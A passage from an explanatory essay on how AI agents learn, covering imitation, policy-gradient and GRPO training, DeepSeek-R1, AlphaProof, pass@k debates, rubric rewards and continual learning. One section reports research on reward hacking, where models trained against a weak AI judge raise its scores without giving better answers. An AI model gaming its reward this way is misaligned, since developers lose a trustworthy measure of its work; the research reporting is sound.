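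Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network can correct the error. An expert who knows the hidden fact can correct it by saying what they would have done at each point in the learner's own run. This resembles DAgger in practice, although the reason is different. Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to get the same result from a fixed set of recordings.

This problem is small when the agent's observations reveal what the expert knew, because the two predictions are then nearly the same. That is probably true of much written work, where people write down their reasons. It is less true of running a shop. For example, a shopkeeper might double the order for mugs whenever a friend at a magazine phones about an upcoming feature. An agent that has learned to copy those orders without hearing the calls might double an order by chance, expect a rush of customers, and hire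 two extra packers.

If this agent opened a few dozen boxes itself, it would find frogs in about half of them. Training on those results would soon teach it that its own choices don't reveal where the prize is. A record that included the phone calls would also help. Learning only from records therefore does limit a system, but the size of the limit depends on how much the records omit.

### Can a copy beat the original?

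The usual evidence that human examples hold a system back comes from Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

That score isn't a clean test of imitation, because AlphaGo had also learned from self-play, and AlphaGo Zero had a better network design. DeepMind ran a fairer comparison in the same project by training a network of the new design on human games. The comparison showed that, at least in Go, predicting good players and playing well are different skills. The network trained on human games predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of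 starting to train.

The Go results show that training on outcomes can outperform imitation, but they leave open whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes can. They trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers didn't tell them the rules, show them a board or reward them for winning.

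The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its records did, while near 0 it nearly always plays the most common move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the remaining 60% divide evenly among six different blunders. A model that copies these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time. A model that always plays the most common move, in effect taking a vote among the players, finds it every time because only 10% of players choose each blunder. Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal imitator that only copies frequencies can't beat the best person it copies if all those people face the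 same situations, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where an ordinary player might make a mistake that loses the game. Low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The vote stops helping when people make the same mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not become better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, whereas a 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that a 2000-rated player has. The data fit this explanation, since moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 group's games.

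Following the majority can also make an imitator do worse. In the January example, an imitator that chooses each action as often as the shopkeepers did earns an average of $1,060. An imitator that always takes the most common action cuts its prices every time and earns only $1,000.

### Putting together what different people know

A model can also outperform its demonstrators by means other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes three ways and tests them in a world of made-up facts. Simulated experts write paragraphs about fictional people, places and jobs, each getting some facts right and others wrong. GPT-2, a small language model, trains on the paragraphs and then answers questions.

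When the errors were random, voting let the model answer over 80% of the questions correctly, even though each of the 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right. The experts made different mistakes, so the correct answer, which about 20% of them gave, was usually more common than any single wrong answer.

Experts tend to share misconceptions about subjects outside their own. Abreu and colleagues found that a model that imitates them can still do better than any of them if they write mostly about what they know. Most text about customs law comes from people who deal with customs, so a model that copies the usual text on a subject is copying its specialists. The model became highly accurate when there were enough experts who kept mostly to their own subjects, even though no expert knew more than a tenth of the facts. A shop agent trained this way could know about customs, photography and pricing,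 which few shopkeepers do.

The last way is to combine facts known by different people. One expert might know that a potter lives in a certain town, and another that the town is in a certain country. A model that learns the general pattern of linking such facts can name the potter's country, although neither expert could. It can therefore reach conclusions that appear nowhere in the records, but only ones that follow from what is already there. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework.

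Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) doubt that imitators manage this kind of recombination in practice. In *Beyond Mimicry*, they call current imitation agents "sophisticated memorisation machines" that fail when the context changes. For example, an agent that has mastered one floor plan may fail in another. They want researchers to measure how far a task can move from the training examples before an agent's success rate drops below a chosen level. That measurement would be useful, but *Beyond Mimicry* is a position paper with no new experiments, and they blame the way researchers train and test imitators more than imitation itself. Their description also fits narrow agents much better than those built on large language models.

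### Copying other agents

Recent work on computer agents gives a good idea of how much imitation can still add. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built TerminalHorizon, a system that makes training tasks from 25 professional fields for agents that work through typed commands. Another AI agent tries each task to check that the hard part hasn't already been done. In a task about calibrating a radio telescope, for instance, the supplied tools did the difficult calculations, so the system removed those functions and left the calculations to the agent.

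A strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempted 1,535 of these tasks twice each. After filtering, Zou and colleagues used 2,852 of the recorded attempts to fine-tune Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. There was no reinforcement learning in this step. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. It also improved on all the other tests, including some rather distant from the training tasks:

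| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 41.6 | 55.8 |
| AutomationBench (office automation, tasks fully passed) | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| VitaBench (deliveries, local services and travel) | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 93.3 |

The quality of the recordings apparently mattered more than their number. Another team fine-tuned the same model on about 32,000 attempts, more than ten times as many, and reached 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. TerminalHorizon's attempts were much longer than those in other public collections and averaged 53 exchanges between the agent and the computer.

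The fine-tuned model seems to have learned working habits as well as commands. Zou and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models 12 hours each to write a program that would combine partial 3D scans into one scene. The original stopped after 12 minutes, based on its score on a test it had made up. The fine-tuned model used the full 12 hours. It found that a similar test mostly rewarded copying a single scan, and changed its method. It scored 49 out of 100 on the hidden test, compared with 22 for the original. It also did better in the other three long trials, but each model attempted each trial only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

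A separate AI model reviewed each attempt for sound reasoning and useful progress, without seeing the final score or being told whether the attempt had succeeded. The team didn't keep only the successful attempts, which would have made this a kind of learning from outcomes. In a sample of 100 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded half the time. If that rate held throughout, at least 1,300 of the 2,852 training examples were failures.

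Those failures may be part of why the method works. An expert who never makes mistakes leaves no examples of how to recover, and without them a student's errors compound. A teacher that misreads a log file, notices and goes back provides such an example, without anyone having to answer questions about the student's own mistakes.

Outcomes still influenced the training in other ways. The reviewer could read test results and error messages in the recordings, and it rejected attempts that made no progress. More importantly, the teacher was itself an AI model that probably gained some of its skill through reinforcement learning. TerminalHorizon is therefore strong evidence that imitation can still improve an agent a great deal, but weak evidence about how capable an agent could become by imitating people. The student's improvement over its starting point also doesn't show that an imitator can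 outperform its teacher.

### The ceiling that remains

A system that only imitates people can do better than they do, and it won't necessarily fail at long tasks, at least when the training fits the expert well. But it has no way to detect that the usual answer is wrong, because its training takes no account of results.

Imitating people does not seriously limit a system in much ordinary work. Most accountants fill in a tax return correctly, and the few who don't make different mistakes, so an imitator with access to their working notes could be better than nearly all of them. The limit becomes serious where a whole profession shares a mistake, or where the best strategy is one nobody has tried. Go turned out to be such a case, even though people had studied it for thousands of years.

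An imitator can combine familiar ideas into something new, so it isn't always clear which strategies count as untried. It might well propose a pricing plan that no shopkeeper has ever used. But it would have only the judgement it had learned from people to tell it whether that plan was better than a bad one, and if they were all wrong about January sales, it would be wrong too.

Even this limit applies only to pure imitation. An agent that had copied the January shopkeepers could hold its prices for a few weeks, see that it was earning $200 a week more, and change its policy. That would take very little experience compared with the records it had learned from. There is a separate dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at using those it already has.

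## How does an agent learn from the outcomes of its actions?

For an agent to learn from a week's sales, its developers need a rule that turns the sales figure into small adjustments to the parameters of its network. Most current methods use a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one.

### The policy gradient

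In symbols, the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

$J$ is the expected return. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make the action $a_t$ more likely in the situation $h_t$. It is multiplied by the advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the result was than expected. The whole expression is an average over the agent's own attempts, so the agent can estimate it by acting, without a formula for how customers behave.

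The agent that copied the January shopkeepers cuts its prices 70% of the time and earns $1,060 a week on average. Holding prices earns $1,200, an advantage of $140, and cutting them earns $1,000, an advantage of -$60. The update therefore makes holding more likely each time the agent holds and cutting less likely each time it cuts. If the update didn't subtract the average, both actions would have large positive weights, and a few weeks of cutting by chance would make the agent more likely to cut. These errors would cancel out over many weeks, but learning would take much longer.

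Imitation fits the same formula. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same gradient, but with examples from people and a weight of 1 on every token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the examples itself and the weight can be negative. A negative weight pushes the model away from its own mistakes, which demonstrations can't do because they only push it towards what somebody did.

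### Comparing attempts with each other

The agent needs an estimate of what result to expect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the result. That network is usually about as large as the agent's own, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because a language model usually gets its only reward after the last token.

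*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average score serves as the expected result. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rare results count for more:

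| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so if a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too. GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the policy, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

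When all eight attempts fail, the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to keep the standard deviation above a small positive minimum. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard problems. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, all eight will fail 92% of the time. A group of 64 fails completely only 53% of the time, but requires eight times as many attempts. This is the basis of Patel's case for starting from imitation, since GRPO cannot improve a model that never succeeds.

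### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a large model could learn by this method. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pre-trained model without fine-tuning it on any demonstrations. A program rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics, code and logic, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model attempted each question 16 times and made about 5.3 million attempts in total, over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each.

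The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step.

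R1-Zero's output also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, the released model, DeepSeek brought back some imitation, starting with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at the tasks. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential". Much of the later work on language models uses GRPO or a variant of it.

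Pre-training, however, had already enabled R1-Zero to succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. On a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time.

The reward was also based only on the answer, and a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a trained model's written steps could be checked and whether its answer depended on them. Training improved both on some tasks, such as advanced geometry, but not reliably on all.

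### Why distant outcomes teach slowly

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. Each result carries 0.81 bits on average if the agent passes 25% of the time, and 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. Late in R1-Zero's training, one attempt could run to 65,536 tokens. Training had to spread a single result over all of them, whereas a demonstration of the same length would have given the model a target for every token. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result.

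Chance makes learning from outcomes even harder in a business. The product photographs from the earlier example cost the shop $300 and bring in $1,500 over the year, a net gain of $1,200. Suppose weather, competitors and luck make the yearly profit vary with a standard deviation of $5,000. The agent would need about 140 years with the photographs and 140 without them to be reasonably sure, from yearly profits alone, that they were worth buying (a difference of two standard errors). Developers could run many copies of the agent at once, but each copy would need its own shop, and they can't make real customers buy faster.

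### Four remedies and what they cost

A value function shortens the wait by predicting the final result while the agent is still working. Suppose it predicts a yearly profit of $40,000, the agent forgets to reorder mugs, and the prediction falls to $38,500. The agent can treat the $1,500 drop as a penalty that same day. The second network in PPO is a value function, so using one brings back the extra memory and computation that GRPO removed. The predictions also have to be accurate, and a value function trained without examples of empty shelves may not lower its forecast at all.

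Intermediate rewards are scores for steps along the way. *DeepSeekMath* found that scoring each step of the reasoning gave better results than scoring only the final answer. But someone has to produce the step scores, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a collection of reasoning steps that trained people had marked carefully. Intermediate rewards can also teach the agent to pursue the wrong goal, as with the chess agent that takes pieces and loses the game.

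Subgoals divide a long task into shorter ones that the agent can practise first, an approach called curriculum learning. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes the aim as using competence on simpler subproblems to support learning on harder ones. One method is to start the agent near the end of a task and gradually move the starting point back. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole task in about 1% of attempts, but if it starts with only five steps left, it finishes in 33%, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. For this to work, developers must be able to put the agent in the middle of a task, which is easy with software but nearly impossible when the task depends on a shop's reputation.

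Planning with a world model lets the agent predict what its actions would do before it takes them. It might compare three Christmas orders without buying any mugs. But the plan is only as good as the predictions. If the model predicts each day correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of the next 30 days right only 21% of the time. Planning also uses a lot of computation for every decision.

### AlphaProof

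*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving agent, which combined a value function, subgoals and planning. The agent writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Its observation is the list of things still to prove, and its action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. It receives a reward of -1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs give it a higher total reward.

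AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how many more steps the proof needs. A search then runs the most promising tactics in Lean itself to get the resulting proof states. This lets AlphaProof plan with an exact model of its environment, which almost no agent outside mathematics and games can do.

If a tactic splits a proof into separate parts, the agent has to prove all of them, but only the longest counts towards its reward. A proof that splits into parts of three and seven steps scores -7 for those parts, not -10. This encourages the agent to divide problems evenly.

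AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, so another AI model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result. Some of the translations were wrong, but they were still useful for practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them too.

In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system it reached the silver-medal range. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of the three solutions took two to three days of further reinforcement learning on variants of the problem. More computation made a steady difference on past Olympiad problems:

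| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days, with further learning | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days, with further learning | 58.3% |

AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Before that, AlphaProof had also learned by imitation, through pre-training on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and fine-tuning on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. The results are strong evidence for learning from outcomes when checking is perfect and each attempt takes few resources, but neither condition holds for a shop.

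### Longer agent tasks in 2026

Much of the research in 2026 is on extending these methods to agents that use a computer over many turns. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) divides credit assignment methods into those that add scores for intermediate steps and those that derive finer-grained credit from the attempts themselves.

*T1* (2026) belongs to the first group. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on long tasks in the Linux command line. A task might require the agent to search hundreds of software changes for the one that introduced a fault, repair the fault and prove that the repair works. The reward is the number of separate checks that the agent's work passes. This helps when all eight attempts at a task fail, because they may still pass different numbers of checks, such as two, five or seven. The developers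 also brought back the value function and trained it with a learning rate 30 times the policy's.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests agents rather than training them, but it scores subtasks for a similar reason. A pass or fail result for the whole task doesn't show how far an agent got.

In the second group, *Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent help assign credit to its own actions. When the record of a long search grows too large, the model writes a summary and cites the turns that mattered most. The training method then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same question, and gives the useful ones more weight. This beat the strongest earlier methods on difficult search and research questions. It depends on the model citing the right turns, though the comparison with failed attempts offers some protection when the model cites the wrong ones.

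*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt, which is crude, with credit for each step, which is more precise but noisy. The method sets the mixture for each step according to how unlikely the response was under the model's own probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared in two simulated settings, household chores described in text and online shopping, though only with fairly small models.

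These tasks are long by 2024 standards but short for a business. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of 20 very large software projects, reports that top agents finish most Terminal-Bench tasks within an hour. A year in the shop lasts 8,760 hours. Better credit assignment helps an agent learn more from each result, but the agent still has to wait until next Christmas to see how that season goes.

### Does it create abilities or make them more reliable?

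R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points. This may be because the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it learned to reliably produce solutions it could already find occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If researchers make $n$ attempts and $c$ succeed, they estimate

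$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 is closer to measuring the range of problems that a model can solve at all, if someone can recognise the right answer among 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models won when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. The results for one model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems held back from its training, are typical:

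| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can improve a model's average performance while reducing the number of problems it can reliably solve when given many attempts. Suppose training raises its success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%. But its chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from near certainty to 23%.

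Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since many AIME answers are small whole numbers. But Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found that the original models had usually reasoned correctly at least once. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes every test. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* reported a similar result, in which reinforcement learning improved the model's majority vote but not its pass@k.

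Imitation did better on this measure. A model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every $k$. This counts against the view that models can learn something new only from outcomes, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly by reinforcement.

Yue and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. Giving the model 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 raised its pass@k slightly, but the original model still overtook it. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the original's also helped only a little. They left open whether larger-scale training could take a model past its original range.

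Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offered an explanation for the lost range. If a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. Most of the training goes to such problems. It can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, but it can make the model favour a few familiar solutions and lose rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, their model's pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

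They then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO gives no training signal on these problems, because it subtracts the group's average reward and every attempt has the same reward. They instead used a reward of -1 for each failure and didn't subtract the average. Each update made the wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for untried ones. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

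Even with ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues analysed this source of error, but their experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

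Other work is divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that its method did better mainly because the model kept its ability to solve problems it could sometimes solve before training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by having a teacher help with problems at the edge of a model's range before reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied the new ideas, and reinforcement learning helped the model retain them.

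The results for agents look different. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of turns in each, and found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do on tasks that required combining several uses of a tool. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

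One likely reason is that an agent can become able to finish a long task by getting more reliable at each step, even if it learns no new steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and training raises the agent's chance of getting each one right from 80% to 95%. Before training, it would finish about twice in ten billion attempts. Afterwards, it would finish about once in 170, and would have a 78% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

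AlphaProof gives the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it did not start with. The final agent solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search per problem, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues restricted their claim to current methods and suggested that longer training, better exploration and interaction over many turns might overcome the limit. Their finding still seems right for standard training on problems with a single answer, but it is a poor guide to what long training on long tasks can do.

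### When no program can check the result

Most of a shopkeeper's work can't be graded against a known correct answer. For such tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Another language model scores the agent's work on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. A rubric for a pricing plan might give two points for including postage, two for considering competitors and one for being concise.

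*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that a rubric can split quality into parts that a judge can assess separately, even where there is no single right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, says rubrics are also useful where an answer can be checked, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. It describes work in which combining answer checks with rubric scores did better than using either alone.

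The agent may learn to raise the judge's scores without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained models against one judge and then had three stronger judges from different model families mark the answers. When the training judge was weak, its scores rose a lot during training, but the other judges' scores did not show the same improvement. The weak judge gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, or for things the answer had not stated.

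A stronger judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Applying the rubric more carefully couldn't fix a second fault. Answers that did well on the rubric could seem worse overall to judges who had no rubric, because they had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. It is easier to write criteria for what an answer should include than for everything it should leave out.

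For the same reason, DeepSeek avoided learned judges for R1's reasoning tasks and used reward models only for general helpfulness and safety. In the last stage of training, it added the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Developers can combine AI judges with any results they can measure. *SWE-Marathon* does this to grade projects too large for a single test, such as copying an entire web application. It uses several kinds of automatic checks, an AI judge that can act as an agent when examining the work, and separate measures against cheating.

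A rubric works well when an expert can recognise good work by reading it, as with a clear explanation or a well-organised report. But it is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. A judge can confirm that a pricing plan includes postage, but not that customers will pay $14 for a mug. The shopkeeper could test the rubric by comparing its scores for past plans with the profits that followed. If high-scoring plans had not earned more than low-scoring ones, training the agent on the rubric would only teach it to write plans that look good.

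## Can an agent go on learning after its training ends?

Developers normally freeze a model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, before they release it. Suppose the shop agent runs a half-price sale in March and loses money. No training algorithm is running to make such sales less likely, so the agent will avoid the same mistake in April only if it stores the lesson outside its weights.

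An agent could keep what it learns in its context window, the text that a model can read at one time, which could hold March's orders and messages along with the agent's own reasoning. It might also write in external notes that half-price sales lose money, then check those notes before planning the next sale. Developers can also keep updating the weights after release, so that the failed sale changes the agent's behaviour directly.

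| Where the lesson is | What it can hold | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The full record, up to a limit | Until the task ends or the window fills up | More computation as the record gets longer |
| External notes | Whatever the agent wrote down | Until someone deletes or changes them | The agent has to write a useful note and find it again |
| Weights | Facts, habits and skills, including ones that are hard to put into words | Until later training overwrites them | Training, damage to old skills, and new safety tests |

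*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that testing is the biggest obstacle to updating weights. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. If the shop agent's weights changed every night, last month's review would describe a different agent.

### Learning with frozen weights

Notes alone can improve an agent's work. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent attempted each task four times. After each attempt, it found out whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a rule for next time. This raised the success rate of Mistral Large, an open model, to 1.6 times its rate without notes. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline.

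However, the agent was repeating the same tasks, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new one. Even with the correct actions to learn from, it never solved 62 of the 84 tasks that the model had failed without notes. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

One clear advantage of notes over weights is that a different model can read them. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model.

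In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used shared notes for more open-ended learning. They put groups of three agents into separate copies of the game Minecraft, with no set task. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and acted by writing short programs. At the end of each game day, they recorded what they had learned and saved the programs that worked, so that the others could use them. Within 30 game days, groups based on each of four language models had obtained obsidian, a material that takes many steps to prepare for. Two earlier systems that the researchers rebuilt for comparison did not obtain it. A new group using a different model also survived better and progressed further when it started with another group's knowledge.

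### Why changing the weights is difficult

Updating the weights can go wrong in two ways. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during training on new ones, which happens because many skills share the same weights. If developers trained the shop agent only on Christmas orders, it might get worse at tax returns. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in the ability to learn anything new. After years of updates, the agent might need far more examples to learn a new customs rule than it would have at the start.

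Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. For each task, they trained a network to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 pictures, then tested it on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores meant the network was getting worse at learning. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and with some settings they did worse.

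In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five new classes of picture at a time, up to 100. Its earlier learning helped at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

The results were worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and it did worse after each change. When the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. An agent that learns by acting keeps changing its own training data, so it can lose plasticity even in a world that doesn't change.

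Inside these networks, many units (the artificial neurons) had almost stopped responding, and the rest had become too similar to each other. Ordinary training starts with random weights and then only adjusts them, so it has no good way to replace this lost variety. Dohare and colleagues therefore developed continual backpropagation, which does the ordinary training and also replaces a few little-used units as it goes:

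1. At each update, the algorithm scores every unit by how much it contributes to the next layer. The score $u$ is a running average, $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections.
2. When a replacement is due, it picks the unit with the lowest score, ignoring any that are too new to judge.
3. It gives that unit random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's answers at first.
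4. It protects the new unit for a set number of updates, so that training has time to find a use for it.

The algorithm rarely replaces units. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, it replaces about one every 200 updates. This was enough to keep the networks able to learn in all three experiments, although the robot experiment also needed a small penalty on large weights.

The experiments don't show that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting, because the researchers tested each network only on its current task in the first experiment and kept training it on the old pictures as well in the second. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" by combining this method with a separate step size for every weight, as in his OaK design. He and Javed have yet to demonstrate that in a large language model.

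### What happens in language models

Larger models lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn a ninth language, Vietnamese. All except the smallest models got better at this for a while, but every model eventually got worse. According to the formula they fitted, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

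The same formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. For a trillion parameters it gives roughly 540 trillion tokens, about 35 times the amount used to pre-train Kimi K2. This is a huge extrapolation from small models, but if it is even roughly right, forgetting is the more urgent problem for the largest models. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

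In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured forgetting by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below -10 °C. When they trained the model on repeated statements of each fact, by the end it could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19. When they instead used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings and practical consequences, it could answer 46%.

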